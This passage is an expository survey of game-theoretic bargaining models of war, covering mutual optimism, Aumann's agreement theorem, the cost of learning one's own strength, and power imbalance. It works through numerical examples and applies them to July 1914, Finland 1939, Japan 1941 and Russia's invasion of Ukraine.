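Fey and Ramsay find a similar gap in a model by William Reed, in which D's strength is equally likely to take any value within a range. An ultimatum keeps the peace only if war costs at least twice the minimum needed for some peaceful procedure to exist. When costs fall between these two levels, negotiating differently could prevent a war. When costs are below the minimum, a different procedure is not enough, and Fey and Ramsay suggest that a rich third party could subsidise a settlement. With costs of 0.05 each, a subsidy of 0.05 would be enough to satisfy both S and a strong D, but the subsidy needed can approach the value of the whole prize when the costs of war are very low.

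Fey and Ramsay find that, under each kind of uncertainty, a side can benefit from hidden strength or resolve only if the bargaining carries some risk of war. They also find that greater hidden strength never makes a side worse off, and that the weakest versions of a side avoid war while the strongest may be certain to fight.

These patterns assume that a dispute ends in either a settlement or a war. In *Uncertainty in Crisis Bargaining with Multiple Policy Options*, Kenkel and Schram (2023) add measures short of war, such as sanctions, cyberattacks and limited air strikes. In one of their examples, war is worth 0.1 to a weak defender and 0.2 to a strong one, while a limited strike is worth 0.05 to the weak defender and 0.3 to the strong one. The strong defender therefore prefers the strike, and only the weak one goes to war. They compare this to Israel's air strike on a nuclear reactor in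 Syria. Israel had a secret electronic way to disable Syrian air defences, which would have helped it in a war but also allowed it to destroy the reactor without one.

### When news about strength makes war more likely

Uncertainty can lead S to gamble, so better information often reduces the risk of war, but it sometimes raises it. In *Learning to Fight*, Fey (2015) gives the side making the offer one piece of imperfect news about its chance of winning, which could come from spies or from watching another country's war. Before the news, that side considers every chance from zero to one equally likely. If the combined costs of war are 0.1, it makes a demand that carries a 90% risk of war. After bad news it is less uncertain and demands less, but the risk of war rises to 96% because the opponent is now more likely to be strong and the demand hasn't fallen enough to offset this.

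But good news is as likely as bad news in this example, and it lowers the risk of war to about 82%. Averaged over the two, the chance of war falls very slightly, to 89%. The example shows that a particular piece of information can make war more likely, but not that a policy of gathering information would.

Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa (2026), in *Learning When to Fight*, consider a side, D, that can spend resources to learn its own strength. States do this through military exercises, weapons tests and proxy wars. One purpose of Russia's 1999 Zapad exercises was to assess how aggressive its foreign policy should be. In their model, neither side knows D's strength at first. D decides whether to find out, and its opponent, S, then makes an offer without knowing whether D did so or what it learned.

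Suppose D's chance of winning could be anything from 0.25 to 0.75, with every value equally likely, and fighting would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1875. War is then worth 0.3125 to D on average. If D could not learn its strength, S would offer that much and D would accept, so there would be no war.

But that offer also gives D the strongest possible reason to investigate. D is indifferent between accepting and fighting, so it could use almost any information about its strength to choose between them. Learning its strength is therefore worth 0.0625 to D. If S were sure that D had investigated, S would offer 0.4375 to persuade more of the strong versions of D to accept rather than fight. An uninformed D could accept that offer, and learning its strength would then be worth only about 0.016.

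This produces three kinds of behaviour. If learning costs less than 0.016, D always investigates. If it costs more than 0.0625, D never does. In between, D cannot be predictable. If S expected D to be ignorant, it would make the low offer and D would want to investigate. If S expected D to be informed, it would make the high offer and D would save its money. D therefore investigates only some of the time, and S makes an offer that leaves D indifferent about whether to investigate. The formulas of Gibilisco and colleagues give these results:

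| D's cost of learning | What S offers | Chance that D learns its strength | Risk of war |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.44 | 100% | 25% |
| 0.04 | 0.36 | 87% | 35% |
| 0.06 | 0.32 | 81% | 40% |
| 0.07 | 0.31 | 0% | none |

As learning becomes harder, D does less of it, which alone would reduce the risk of war. But S's offer also has to fall, because D will make the extra effort only if the offer is close enough to D's average value for war. The lower offer makes a D that does investigate more likely to find that it should fight. This second effect is stronger, so the risk of war rises until learning is too hard to be worthwhile. The risk is therefore highest when D has private information less often than it would if learning were easy.

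Moderate learning costs are also the most dangerous when uncertainty about D's strength is large compared with the costs of war, but for a different reason. S then offers an informed D less than it would offer an ignorant one, because D's strength could vary so much that a slightly higher offer would prevent few wars. If S makes this low offer to a D that has not investigated, D refuses, and they fight a war that S would have made a higher offer to avoid had it known D was ignorant. In this case, learning can prevent a war, since D may discover that it is weak and should accept.

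This effect can be small. If D's chance of winning is anywhere between one in six and five in six, and each side loses 0.125 by fighting, the risk of war is 62.5% when D always investigates. The risk rises to about 63% when investigating becomes just hard enough that D occasionally skips it. As investigating gets harder still, S makes the higher offer more often and the risk falls to 49%. Beyond that point, D stops investigating and the risk disappears.

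### When more uncertainty means more war

The risk of war depends on how uncertain D is, as well as on the cost of resolving that uncertainty. Suppose investigating costs 0.04 in the first example. While the gap between D's highest and lowest possible chances of winning is less than 0.32, investigating is not worthwhile and there is no war. Just above 0.32, D starts to investigate some of the time and the risk of war jumps to about 30%. The risk continues to rise as the gap widens.

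Gibilisco and colleagues prove that more uncertainty never reduces the risk of war when all of it is about relative strength. More uncertainty can reduce the risk only if at least some of it is about D's own costs of fighting, the uncertainty is large compared with the costs of war, and the cost of learning is moderate. Greater uncertainty may then lead D to investigate every time instead of only sometimes, so that it no longer refuses low offers out of ignorance. In one of their examples, where only D's costs are uncertain, the risk falls from about 71% to 67% when D starts investigating every time.

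The difference again arises because D's strength affects both sides. When uncertainty is large, the D that would only just accept S's offer is weaker than average. If the uncertainty is about strength, S has a better than average chance of beating this D, so it has less reason to raise its offer to avoid a fight. This makes S offer even less, and D gains less from investigating because it would probably refuse anyway. So while more uncertainty about costs can lead D to investigate more reliably, more uncertainty about strength doesn't.

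Gibilisco and colleagues see some support for this in a 2025 working paper by Denis Tchaouchev on the spread of gunpowder artillery in the fifteenth century. Tchaouchev found that early uncertainty about how well cannons worked increased conflict, and that conflict declined once battlefield use had brought states' beliefs closer together.

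## Whether rational opponents can both expect to win

In the ultimatum example, S estimates its chance of winning at 0.45 before it makes its offer, while a strong D estimates its own at 0.7. Each has reasoned correctly from what it knows. But a side's willingness to fight is evidence of its strength, and game theorists have debated whether two rational sides can still both expect to gain from a war once each can see that the other is ready to fight.

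### Why rational people should not agree to disagree

The argument starts from the common prior, the assumption that rational agents begin with the same beliefs and differ only because they have seen different evidence. Harsanyi defends this assumption with a thought experiment, which can be illustrated with two generals who disagree about a coming war. If they lost everything they had learned, including their training and intelligence reports, they would have no reason to disagree, so any difference in their current beliefs must come from a difference in what they have seen.

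Critics reply that rational people must revise their beliefs correctly but can start from different ones. Suppose one general initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a new tank is reliable, and another thinks 80%. The tank then passes a trial that a reliable tank passes 80% of the time and an unreliable one 40% of the time. If both generals see this result and revise their beliefs correctly, they still disagree, with the first now at 67% and the second at 89%.

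Disagreement is much harder to sustain when both sides share a prior. In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that if two rational agents share a prior and their estimates of an event's probability are common knowledge, the estimates must be equal. Common knowledge means that each agent knows both estimates, knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

To prove this, suppose it is common knowledge that A puts its chance of winning at 0.7 and that B puts A's chance at 0.4. B can't see A's evidence, but it knows that whatever A has seen must lead to an estimate of 0.7. If we average over everything A might have seen, A's chance of winning is therefore 0.7. The same reasoning about B's evidence gives 0.4. But both figures are averages over the same set of possibilities, weighted by the same prior, so they can't differ.

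Aumann's theorem doesn't apply to generals who keep their estimates secret. A government's boasts about its army are not honest reports of what it believes, but a decision to fight is harder to hide.

### A bet that nobody should take

Fey and Ramsay, in *Mutual Optimism and War*, illustrate the problem with a dice game. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. They then say simultaneously whether they want to play. If both agree, each pays a fee of less than 1/6, and the player with the higher number wins 1 from the other. Neither wins anything in a tie. If either declines, nobody wins or pays anything.

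Suppose Alice considers only her own roll. With a four she would beat three of Bob's six possible numbers and lose to two, so she expects to gain 1/6 before the fee. She should apparently play with a four, five or six, and so should Bob. But the game takes place only if Bob agrees to it, and Bob's agreement tells Alice something about his roll. Her expected gain, before the fee, depends on what she thinks he would play with:

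| Alice's roll | Bob might have any number | Bob plays only with 4, 5 or 6 | Bob plays only with 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 1/6 | −2/3 | −1 |
| 5 | 1/2 | 0 | −1 |
| 6 | 5/6 | 2/3 | 0 |

If Bob plays only with a four or better, Alice loses on average with a four and breaks even with a five, which doesn't cover the fee, so she should play only with a six. Bob can work this out too, so he also plays only with a six. But then every game is a tie and both players still pay the fee, so neither should ever agree to play, whatever they roll.

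Fey and Ramsay compare a high roll to a secret report that a country's troops are excellent. Two governments with such reports might each expect to win, until they consider what the other's willingness to fight implies.

### The theorem

Fey and Ramsay published a general version of this argument in 2007. They say that mutual optimism occurs when each side, judging by its own information, expects to do better by fighting than by settling. Their theorem has these conditions:

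- Both sides have a common prior and draw every correct inference from their evidence.
- Both know that war is wasteful. The two sides' true chances of winning add up to one, and so do their shares in a settlement, but fighting also costs each of them something.
- War needs both sides' consent. If one stands firm, the other can still choose the settlement.
- The terms of the settlement can depend on the facts, including each side's true strength, but not on who chose to settle.
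- The choice to fight is evident to both sides before the war starts, so it is common knowledge.

Under these conditions, war cannot happen in equilibrium. Suppose both sides chose to fight in some situations. A would do so only if it expected war to be worth at least as much as the settlement, so across those situations its average chance of winning must be at least its average share of the settlement plus its cost of war. The same is true of B. The two sides' chances of winning add up to one, and so do their shares, so adding the two conditions would require one to be at least as large as one plus the combined costs of war, which is impossible.

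The proof depends on both sides averaging over the same situations, as in Aumann's theorem. These are the situations where both have chosen to fight, and each side knows it is in one of them because it can see that war is coming. Economists had already used this reasoning to show that it can't be common knowledge between two rational people that both will gain by trading a risky asset. Fey and Ramsay extended it to cases where the value of not trading, which in war is the value of the settlement, is also uncertain.

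They also describe the result in terms of two countries with a hot line between them. If the countries know that they are about to fight, at least one will want to call with a proposal that the other will accept.

Fey and Ramsay accept that private information can lead to war, since S may rationally make a low offer that a strong D refuses. But they think this war happens because S can't raise its offer once the refusal has revealed D's strength, not because both sides expect to do well in it.

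### Leaders who misread the evidence

Real leaders don't draw every correct inference. If a government's spies always report when a rival starts to arm and otherwise send nothing, a careful leader infers from their silence that the rival isn't arming, but a busy one may not. Other leaders ignore reports they don't like. Fey and Ramsay prove that the theorem still holds in both cases. It holds if leaders never rule out the truth and if, whenever their lists of possibilities in two situations overlap, one list contains all of the other. A leader who ignores some news meets this condition, because ignoring it only makes the list longer than necessary.

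Other mistakes can cause war, as a simplified version of one of their examples shows. A may have one of two weaknesses, either of which would make it lose the war. The chance of each is 2/7, and there is a 3/7 chance that A has neither and would win. If A has neither, it knows this. If it has one, it considers that weakness possible but overlooks the other, so it puts its chance of winning at 3/5. B knows only the initial odds and puts its own chance at 4/7. Suppose the prize is worth 1, a settlement would split it evenly, and each side would lose 0.05 by fighting, whoever wins. When A has a weakness, it expects 0.55 from war and B expects about 0.52, so both prefer war to the 0.5 they would get by settling.

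Fey and Ramsay also show that mistakes of this kind are equivalent to having different priors. For any model in which leaders start from the same beliefs but misread the evidence, there is another in which they start from different beliefs but read the evidence correctly, and vice versa. Both sides have the same incentives in each model. So if leaders' priors differ enough, mutual optimism can cause war even when everyone reasons well.

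The theorem therefore does little to undermine Blainey's own account, because patriotic fervour may well make leaders rule out the truth. It counts against the later, rationalist version of his argument, in which two clear-headed governments are both optimistic because each knows things the other doesn't.

### Who can keep the peace

Slantchev and Tarar defended the rationalist version in 2011. They found no error in Fey and Ramsay's proof but objected to its conditions, above all the one about consent. Fey and Ramsay let either side avoid war by choosing to settle, so one side can impose peace on an opponent who would rather fight.

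Slantchev and Tarar give an example in which S and D each have an even chance of winning and war costs each of them 0.25, so war is worth 0.25 to each. The settlement gives S 0.8 and D 0.2. D would do better to fight, but under Fey and Ramsay's conditions S chooses to negotiate and D has to take the 0.2. Since there is no uncertainty in the example, the two sides' beliefs don't explain the peace. In the ultimatum model, S would have to offer D at least 0.25 to avoid a war.

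Slantchev and Tarar's *Online Appendix for "Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War"* (2010) uses the war in Iraq to argue that a country can't secure peace just by declining to fight. If it could, the United States could have defeated the insurgents by ignoring them. Saddam Hussein tried not fighting the invasion, and it didn't help him.

The hot line has the same problem. Slantchev and Tarar modelled it by letting S make a new offer each time D refuses one, for as long as S likes. War never happens in this model, but S never concedes anything either. S prefers the status quo to fighting, and D can't attack while the talks go on, so S keeps making offers that D won't accept. Slantchev and Tarar call this result silly and conclude that a sensible model must include some point at which a refusal leads to war. Otherwise, D can't put pressure on S or show that it is strong.

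They also object to the condition that the terms of a settlement can't depend on who chose to settle. Suppose S gains an extra 0.03 if it stands firm and D backs down, but loses 0.27 if D is willing to fight. S will stand firm whenever it thinks the chance of a fight is below 10%, and sometimes D will fight. A small reward for standing firm is therefore enough to make war possible again, even though either side could still have chosen peace. With full information there would be no war in this game.

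Fey and Ramsay excluded rewards for standing firm while the other side negotiates because they wanted to be sure that any war in their model came from optimism. In one of their examples, each side gets everything if it stands firm while the other negotiates, and nothing if the roles are reversed, so both always stand firm and fight, although neither is uncertain about anything. But their condition excludes small rewards as well as large ones, and governments in a crisis usually expect better terms if the other side gives way first.

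Slantchev and Tarar then argue that the ultimatum model already shows how mutual optimism causes war. They call D optimistic if it is strong, and S optimistic if it thinks D is likely enough to be weak that a low offer is worth the risk (in the earlier notation, if q is no higher than k). A pessimistic S makes an offer that D accepts whether it is weak or strong, and a pessimistic D accepts whatever S offers, so war occurs exactly when both are optimistic. War also requires a decision by each side, since S could have offered more and D could have accepted less.

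They think that the comparison with trade is what led Fey and Ramsay astray. Imagine that two people make a risky trade by shaking hands. I gain from the trade only if my position is strong, so if I put out my hand, you learn that it is. You then withdraw yours, and there is no trade. In a crisis I may put out my hand even when I am weak, in the hope that you will give me what I want rather than shake it. You can't tell whether I am strong or bluffing, so you don't learn enough to back away. (Slantchev's own work on feigned weakness shows that bluffing can go the other way too, but this also makes it harder to learn from what an opponent does.)

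The objection about consent seems decisive against the 2007 theorem as a description of international crises. A government about to be attacked usually can't stop the attack by asking for talks. Fey and Ramsay later described the theorem's conditions as a thought experiment and turned to models in which either side can start a war.

### War without mutual optimism

*Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight* (Fey and Ramsay, 2011) begins with two countries that will keep an even split unless one of them attacks. Each secretly has a new weapon such as poison gas, a defence against it such as gas masks, or neither, with equal probability. A country with the weapon has a 90% chance of beating a country with neither, but only a 30% chance against one with the defence. In every other war the odds are even.

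A country that considers only its own capability puts its chance of winning at about 57% if it has the weapon or the defence, and at 37% if it has neither. If fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.05, countries with either capability are optimistic, because they expect slightly more from war than the half they already hold. But in the unique equilibrium, only countries with the weapon attack.

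A country with gas masks is optimistic because it would do well against an opponent with gas. But an opponent with gas will attack whatever the country does. The country's choice matters only if the opponent isn't attacking, which means that the opponent has no gas and the odds are even, so the country stays at peace. Two countries with gas masks are therefore both optimistic and don't fight, while a country with gas attacks one that has neither gas nor masks and is pessimistic.

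In another example, even pessimists fight. One type of country in three has a hidden vulnerability, which gives any other type a 65% chance of beating it, and all other wars are even. A sound country puts its average chance of winning at 55%. If war costs 0.1, it expects 0.45 from fighting and would rather keep its half. Yet there is an equilibrium in which every sound country attacks. Each reasons that an opponent who isn't attacking must be vulnerable, and war against a vulnerable opponent is worth 0.55. War then breaks out eight times in nine, although nobody was optimistic to begin with. (There is also an equilibrium in which nobody attacks.)

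Fey and Ramsay prove that if either side can start a war, any equilibrium in which war occurs must include some wars without mutual optimism. They compare mutual optimism to the presence of a second student in a shared office. If the light is on when both students are in, but also sometimes when only one is, the second student's presence doesn't explain why it is on.

The two countries in these examples can't bargain, so Slantchev and Tarar could still object. In *Mutual Optimism in the Bargaining Model of War*, Fey and Ramsay (2016) answer this objection by analyzing ultimatums. They first note that Slantchev and Tarar call S optimistic exactly when it is willing to gamble, so it is true by definition that S gambles only when it is optimistic. Oddly, the definition also implies that war becomes less likely as S grows more confident, because the risk of war after a low offer is the chance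 that D is strong. In the earlier example, the risk was 59% when S was barely willing to gamble and 20% when it was fairly sure that D was weak.

They also doubt that D can be called optimistic when it knows the true odds. They show that if D is even slightly unsure about S's strength, war no longer matches Slantchev and Tarar's definition exactly, because a weak D must sometimes fight too. But the chance that a weak D fights falls to zero as D's uncertainty does, so the original result remains a good approximation when D knows nearly everything.

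Larger uncertainty on both sides makes more difference. In one of Fey and Ramsay's models, each side's strength is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A's chance of winning is 0.5 plus a quarter of the gap between A's strength and B's, and war costs each side 0.1. Each knows only its own strength, and A makes an ultimatum. Their formulas for the equilibrium imply the following:

| Pairs of opponents | Share of all pairs | How many of them fight |
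| --- | --- | --- |
| No division that both would prefer to war, given what each knows | 2% | all |
| Estimates of winning that add up to more than one | 50% | about 99% |
| Estimates that add up to one or less | 50% | about 51% |
| All pairs | 100% | about 75% |

Mutual optimism makes war much more likely in this example, but a third of the wars occur without it. Fey and Ramsay conclude that mutual optimism is "at best a partial explanation for war".

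They think signalling causes the wars that occur without mutual optimism. When both sides have secrets, A's demand is a clue to its strength. A stronger A asks for more to show that it is strong, and a slightly weaker one copies it. Some of these demands are more than B will accept, even when neither side thinks it is likely to win. Fey and Ramsay show that this can happen even when A is almost certain to lose, because A's demand depends on how strong it is compared with how strong it might have been, not on whether it expects to win.

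This result depends on the ultimatum, and on the assumption that B takes an unexpectedly large demand as a sign of strength. Under those assumptions, uncertainty on both sides about strength always carries some risk of war unless even the strongest B would rather give up everything than fight.

### What counts as mutual optimism

Much of the disagreement is about what to call the same war. Take the ultimatum example again, where S thinks D is as likely to be strong as weak and war costs each side 0.1. S offers 0.3, D turns out to be strong, and they fight. Whether mutual optimism caused this war depends on the definition:

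| Definition of mutual optimism | Does this war count? |
| --- | --- |
| S is confident enough to gamble and D is strong | Yes |
| Their estimates add up to more than one before the offer | Yes, they add up to 1.15 |
| Before the offer, no division is better than war for both | No, both would accept a share for D between 0.6 and 0.65 |
| Both still prefer war when it is about to start | No, S has learned that D is strong |

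S would have offered more if it had known how strong D was, so its ignorance of D's strength is a cause of the war under any of these definitions.

Slantchev and Tarar insist that the dispute is "not a matter of semantics", and they are partly right. The two sides disagreed in substance about whether a government that wants peace can always get it, and whether there is time for another offer after a refusal. If both were true, rational governments would have little reason to fight over a disagreement about strength. How much a government can learn from its opponent's willingness to fight also matters. In the dice game, Alice learns a great deal from Bob's agreement because he has only one possible reason to agree.

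### July 1914

Debs argues in *Mutual Optimism and War, and the Strategic Tensions of the July Crisis* that governments often have more than one reason to fight. A country may attack because it has good news about the military balance, or because it has high resolve even though it thinks it will probably lose. An opponent who sees only the decision to attack can't tell which reason led to it, so it has less cause to revise its own expectation of winning.

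Suppose half the players in the dice game are now so keen that they play whatever they roll. In one equilibrium, the others play only if they roll a five or a six. If Alice rolls a five and Bob agrees to play, there is a three in four chance that he is one of the keen players and could have any number. Alice therefore expects to gain 0.25 before the fee. If Bob is an ordinary player who has also rolled a five, he expects the same, so both agree to play and expect to gain, even though they will tie.

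The keen players enjoy the game enough to make up for their losses, so it is no longer wasteful for everyone. Fey and Ramsay's theorem still holds when countries' resolve is secret, provided that fighting always involves some loss for both sides. A second motive alone doesn't make the theorem inapplicable. One of its other conditions must also fail, such as the requirement that both countries consent to war.

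Debs applies the argument to the start of the First World War. In July 1914, after the assassination of the Austrian heir, Austria-Hungary sent Serbia an ultimatum with German support. Russia backed Serbia and ordered general mobilization, which was certain to set off a European war. Russia's allies in Paris and its enemies in Berlin both celebrated the news.

If mobilization had clearly signaled that Russia expected to win, it should have worried the Germans. Debs argues that Russian officials lacked confidence in victory but preferred war because their resolve was high. German and French leaders were pleased because each thought its enemy's decision to go to war justified its own plans to attack.

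Public statements were no more reliable. Leaders who fight for other reasons still have reason to predict a quick victory, because the prediction protects their honour and encourages their troops, so an enemy will discount it. Fearon had found evidence of a similar problem earlier in the crisis, when the other side warned that it would fight and leaders dismissed the warnings as bluff. A government that did not intend to fight would have had good reason to give the same warnings.

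The celebrations are weaker evidence of optimism than they seem, because a German leader could welcome Russian mobilization for making Russia look like the aggressor without thinking that the war would go well. Fey and Ramsay suggest that Germany instead fought out of fear of the future. They quote Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, who thought that Germany might soon have to fight Russia anyway and should do so while it "could still emerge fairly well from the struggle". The war would then be the result of a commitment problem, since Russia could not credibly promise not to use its growing power. Both explanations can be partly right, because Moltke's argument for fighting at once also depended on his estimate of how well Germany would do.

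## Misjudgment when one side is much stronger

States often go to war even though both know which of them is stronger. *Assurance and Self-Assurance under Power Imbalance* (Debs 2024) lists the Soviet Union against Finland in 1939, the United States against Japan in 1941, and the United States against Iraq in 1990 and 2003. In each case, the stronger state had at least three times the weaker one's material capabilities by a standard index, and in one case 77 times.

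The ultimatum model allows for such wars because k, S's threshold for gambling on a low offer, does not depend on which side is more likely to win. Suppose D would win with probability 0.3 if strong and 0.1 if weak, and war costs each side 0.05. Both sides know that S would probably win, but k is 0.2/0.3, so S risks war unless it thinks the chance that D is strong is above two in three.

An advantage removes the problem if it is so large that even a strong D would rather give up everything than fight (in the model, ph is no higher than cD). Ruling out the problem depends on this condition, whether the advantage comes from a bigger army or from advanced AI. S may find it hard to tell whether the condition holds. A country fighting for its independence may consider even terrible losses small compared with what is in dispute, in which case a small chance of success is enough to make it fight.

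### Why a stronger side may take more risk

Sechser, in *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, studies a challenger that demands something from a target without knowing how resolved the target is. The challenger can gamble by making a demand that only an unresolved target would meet. Its chance of winning a war does not appear in Sechser's formula for when it should gamble, but strength can still make gambling more attractive. A stronger challenger usually suffers less in a war, so it loses less if the target fights. It also usually does more damage. If Sechser is right to assume that an unresolved target's cost of war is a fixed multiple of a resolved target's, more damage widens the gap between what the two would accept, so the challenger gains more if the gamble succeeds.

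In this example, the multiple is two:

| S's chance of winning | S's cost of war | Cost to a resolved or unresolved D | Least that D will accept | S gambles if the chance that D is resolved is below |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 or 0.2 | 0.4 or 0.3 | 33% |
| 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.2 or 0.4 | 0.2 or nothing | 44% |
| 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.2 or 0.4 | nothing in either case | S can demand everything safely |

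Sechser's formula doesn't cover the last row because it doesn't cap S's demand at the whole good. In this example, a moderate advantage makes S bolder, but a very large one removes the risk.

Sechser's evidence for the effect is mixed. He reports that in 210 attempts at coercion between 1918 and 2001, threats succeeded less often when the target had the military advantage. He presents this as support, but the finding as worded fits the traditional view that strength helps. His other finding, that states with a nuclear advantage tend to fail more often, fits his own view better.

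### Resisting to prevent the next demand

In *Goliath's Curse*, Sechser (2010) earlier proposed a different reason why strong states' threats fail. A weak state that gives in may invite more demands, so it has a reason to fight to protect its reputation. A challenger that understands this can ask for less or offer something in return. But Sechser argues that military strength makes challengers more likely to underestimate how much the target cares about its reputation, and so to compensate it too little.

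The formulas in his later chapter show how much this can matter. With the values in the first row of the table, an unresolved D would settle for 0.3 if this were the only crisis. But if there is an 80% chance of a second crisis over an equally valuable good, D has another reason to fight now: S will then think it is resolved and leave it with 0.4 next time instead of 0.3. An 80% chance of that extra 0.1 is worth 0.08 to D, so it won't accept less than 0.38. If S assumes there will be no second crisis, it offers 0.3, and even an unresolved D fights.

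If S and D agree about the chance of a second crisis, reputation does not make war more likely. S raises its offer to 0.38, but on average it recovers the extra 0.08 in the second crisis, because by then it knows that D is unresolved. S therefore still gambles at the same threshold, 33%.

Debs objects that Goliath's curse depends on the two sides disagreeing about the future. In the 2010 model, the weaker state thinks another crisis is more likely than the stronger one does, and this disagreement grows with the imbalance of power. Debs sees no clear reason why the disagreement should grow. In standard models of reputation, the stronger side is usually more concerned about its reputation because it has more commitments to protect. During the Cold War, for instance, American officials feared that losing one country to communism would endanger other allies.

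The objection shows that reputation alone doesn't explain war between rational states with a common prior, but real governments may not share the same view of the future. A great power may regard a border dispute as finished once it has the land, while its neighbour expects to live beside it indefinitely.

Finland in 1939 is Sechser's main example. Joseph Stalin wanted islands, a naval base and a new border to protect Leningrad from a German attack, and Finland refused. Stalin thought that the Finns would not dare to resist, which was an error about resolve, and that the Red Army would beat them easily, which was an error about capability. The war killed perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers in a little over three months. The refusal also hurt Finland, which finally gave up more territory than Stalin had originally demanded.

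According to Sechser (2022), in *Putin is discovering that overwhelming military power can be a curse*, the Finns surprised even themselves. If so, Stalin underestimated their army more because wars are hard to predict than because Finland was hiding its strength.

### Hoping for a collapse

Debs keeps the assumption that both sides have the same expectations about the future, but allows war to end in stalemate. In his model, S and D divide a prize in each of two periods. S makes an offer, and if D refuses, they fight one round. If the round is decisive, the winner takes the prize in both periods. If it ends in stalemate, neither side gets the first period's prize, and S makes a new offer for the second. When S is stronger, better forces on D's side raise both its chance of winning a decisive round and its chance of surviving to a stalemate.

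In one of Debs's examples, S doesn't know whether D's forces are good or poor. If they are good, D has a one in three chance of holding out for a stalemate and wins three in eight of the rounds that are decisive. If they are poor, D never holds out and wins only one round in sixteen. The losses from fighting are about 0.28 of a prize for S and about 0.03 for D. A prize in the second period is worth half as much as one in the first.

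If there were only one period, D would insist on at least 0.22 if its forces were good and at least 0.03 if they were poor. Compared with offering 0.22, offering 0.03 would gain S 0.19 if D's forces were poor, but lose S 0.65 if they were good, because D would refuse. S would risk the lower offer if it thought the chance of good forces was below 22.5%.

With two periods, S gets the better terms twice. A D with poor forces is also less likely to survive to negotiate again, so it settles for less relative to a D with good forces. The harsh offer now gains S 0.32 if D's forces are poor and still loses it 0.65 if they are good, so S makes the offer when the chance that they are good is at most 33%. Debs concludes that imbalance can cause war because the strong side is tempted to crush the weak one and avoid making concessions later.

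The imbalance has a modest effect in this example. When Debs has the weaker side make the offer, and keeps the other relevant quantities equal, the threshold still rises from 22.5% to 29%. More than half of the increase therefore comes from adding a second period, whichever side is stronger. If S is uncertain only about D's resolve, the second period makes no difference, because a resolved D is no more likely than an unresolved one to survive the first round.

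Debs also finds that a strong side's broken promises don't cause war in this model. If S had to keep its word, D would accept 0.042 of the prize in each period. If S will instead demand more in the second period once it knows that D has poor forces, D expects only 0.031 of the second prize, so it asks for 0.047 of the first. The two deals are worth the same in total, and the risk of war doesn't change.

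This result assumes that D can still fight in the second period with the forces it had in the first, which a state that has disarmed can't do. Muammar Qaddafi agreed to give up Libya's nuclear weapons programme after the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, and in 2011 NATO-backed rebels overthrew and killed him. North Korea's leaders had reason to be sceptical when an American official later recommended the "Libya model" to them. Their fear of being attacked after disarming is closer to a commitment problem, since disarming would itself change the balance of power.

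### Two paths to victory

In the full version of the model, S is much stronger than D and neither side knows the other's capabilities or resolve. D's capabilities affect what war is worth to it more than its resolve does, while for S the reverse is true. Under some further conditions, Debs finds an equilibrium that works like this:

1. S makes a harsh offer, whatever its own capabilities and resolve.
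2. D accepts only if it has both poor forces and low resolve. Otherwise it fights.
3. If D survives the first round, an unresolved S makes a generous offer to end the war. A resolved S makes a harsher one.

The stronger side, S, hopes that the weaker side, D, will collapse at once. If D has good forces, it hopes to survive and find that S is unwilling to go on. In Debs's numerical example, S thinks it has a 94% chance of winning in the first round. With good forces, D has a 25% chance of winning that round and a 33% chance of a stalemate. If S is equally likely to be resolved or unresolved, half of those stalemates lead to a generous offer, so D puts its chance of success at about 42%. The two estimates add up to about 135%, although both sides know S is stronger.

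D's refusal doesn't correct S's estimate, because S thinks D is more likely to have refused out of resolve than because its forces are good. Debs had used the same idea to explain the optimism of July 1914.

The example shows only that such a war is possible. Debs's proof covers cases in which D is almost certain to have poor forces. In the numerical example, the chance of war is about 3%. When D fights, it nearly always has high resolve but poor forces, and it knows that it will probably lose. Both sides see a real path to victory only when D has good forces, which happens in a tiny share of cases.

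Weak states have some reason to doubt a strong state's resolve. In *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy*, Sechser examines 19 American threats made during and after the Cold War and counts only about a quarter of them as successes. He argues that Qaddafi resisted in 2011 because he knew the United States would not send ground troops, as President Obama had publicly promised. Qaddafi was right about the ground troops but still lost, because the rebels did the fighting on the ground.

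### Japan's gamble on American resolve

In 1941, Japan's leaders knew their country was weaker than the United States. The American economy was 4.3 times the size of Japan's, and American military capabilities were about four times as great. In papers for an imperial conference that September, Japanese officials called an American surrender "well-nigh impossible". They hoped instead that early victories, or the surrender of Britain, would turn American opinion against the war.

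Japan was therefore right about relative strength and gambled on resolve. A failed gamble isn't necessarily an error, especially if the alternative looks bad. In *An Economic Theory of War*, Monteiro and Debs (2018) argue that a strong state may hold back a weaker one's economic growth to protect its own security, and that the weaker state may then prefer war. Debs points out that such explanations show why Japan was willing to accept long odds, but not how its leaders thought they might succeed.

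Even as they were losing, Japan's leaders still hoped to outlast the Americans, and by early 1945 they planned to make an invasion of Japan so bloody that the United States would offer better terms. When the Allies demanded surrender in the Potsdam Declaration that July, Prime Minister Kantaro Suzuki took the demand as a sign that the enemy needed to end the war. "If we hold firm, they will yield before we do," he told a group of businessmen. He clearly misjudged the Allies' resolve, because President Roosevelt had insisted on unconditional surrender as early as January 1943.

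By then some Japanese leaders had also misjudged each side's capability. American officials who read Japan's intercepted messages concluded that its army commanders did not realise how inadequate their defences were. On 9 August, after the bombing of Hiroshima, the naval chief of staff doubted that the United States could use more atomic bombs in quick succession. The second bomb fell on Nagasaki that day. The army minister still wanted to fight for better terms, and the cabinet remained divided until the emperor intervened early the next morning. Historians disagree about whether the bombs or the Soviet declaration of war on 8 August did more to end Japan's resistance. Debs argues that the bombs and the declaration together made Japan's plan untenable.

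Debs's account of the American side has less support. He quotes Roosevelt's statements from 1943 and 1944 about destroying Japanese militarism, but what the United States wanted once it was at war doesn't show that it took a hard line in 1941 because it expected Japan to collapse in the first battle.

### Russia's invasion of Ukraine

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 fits that half of the model better. Russia had about five times Ukraine's material capabilities, according to index figures for 2016, the latest available. President Putin hoped to seize Kyiv quickly and replace the government, and most Western analysts also expected a quick Russian victory. But the attack on Kyiv failed, and the war became a stalemate.

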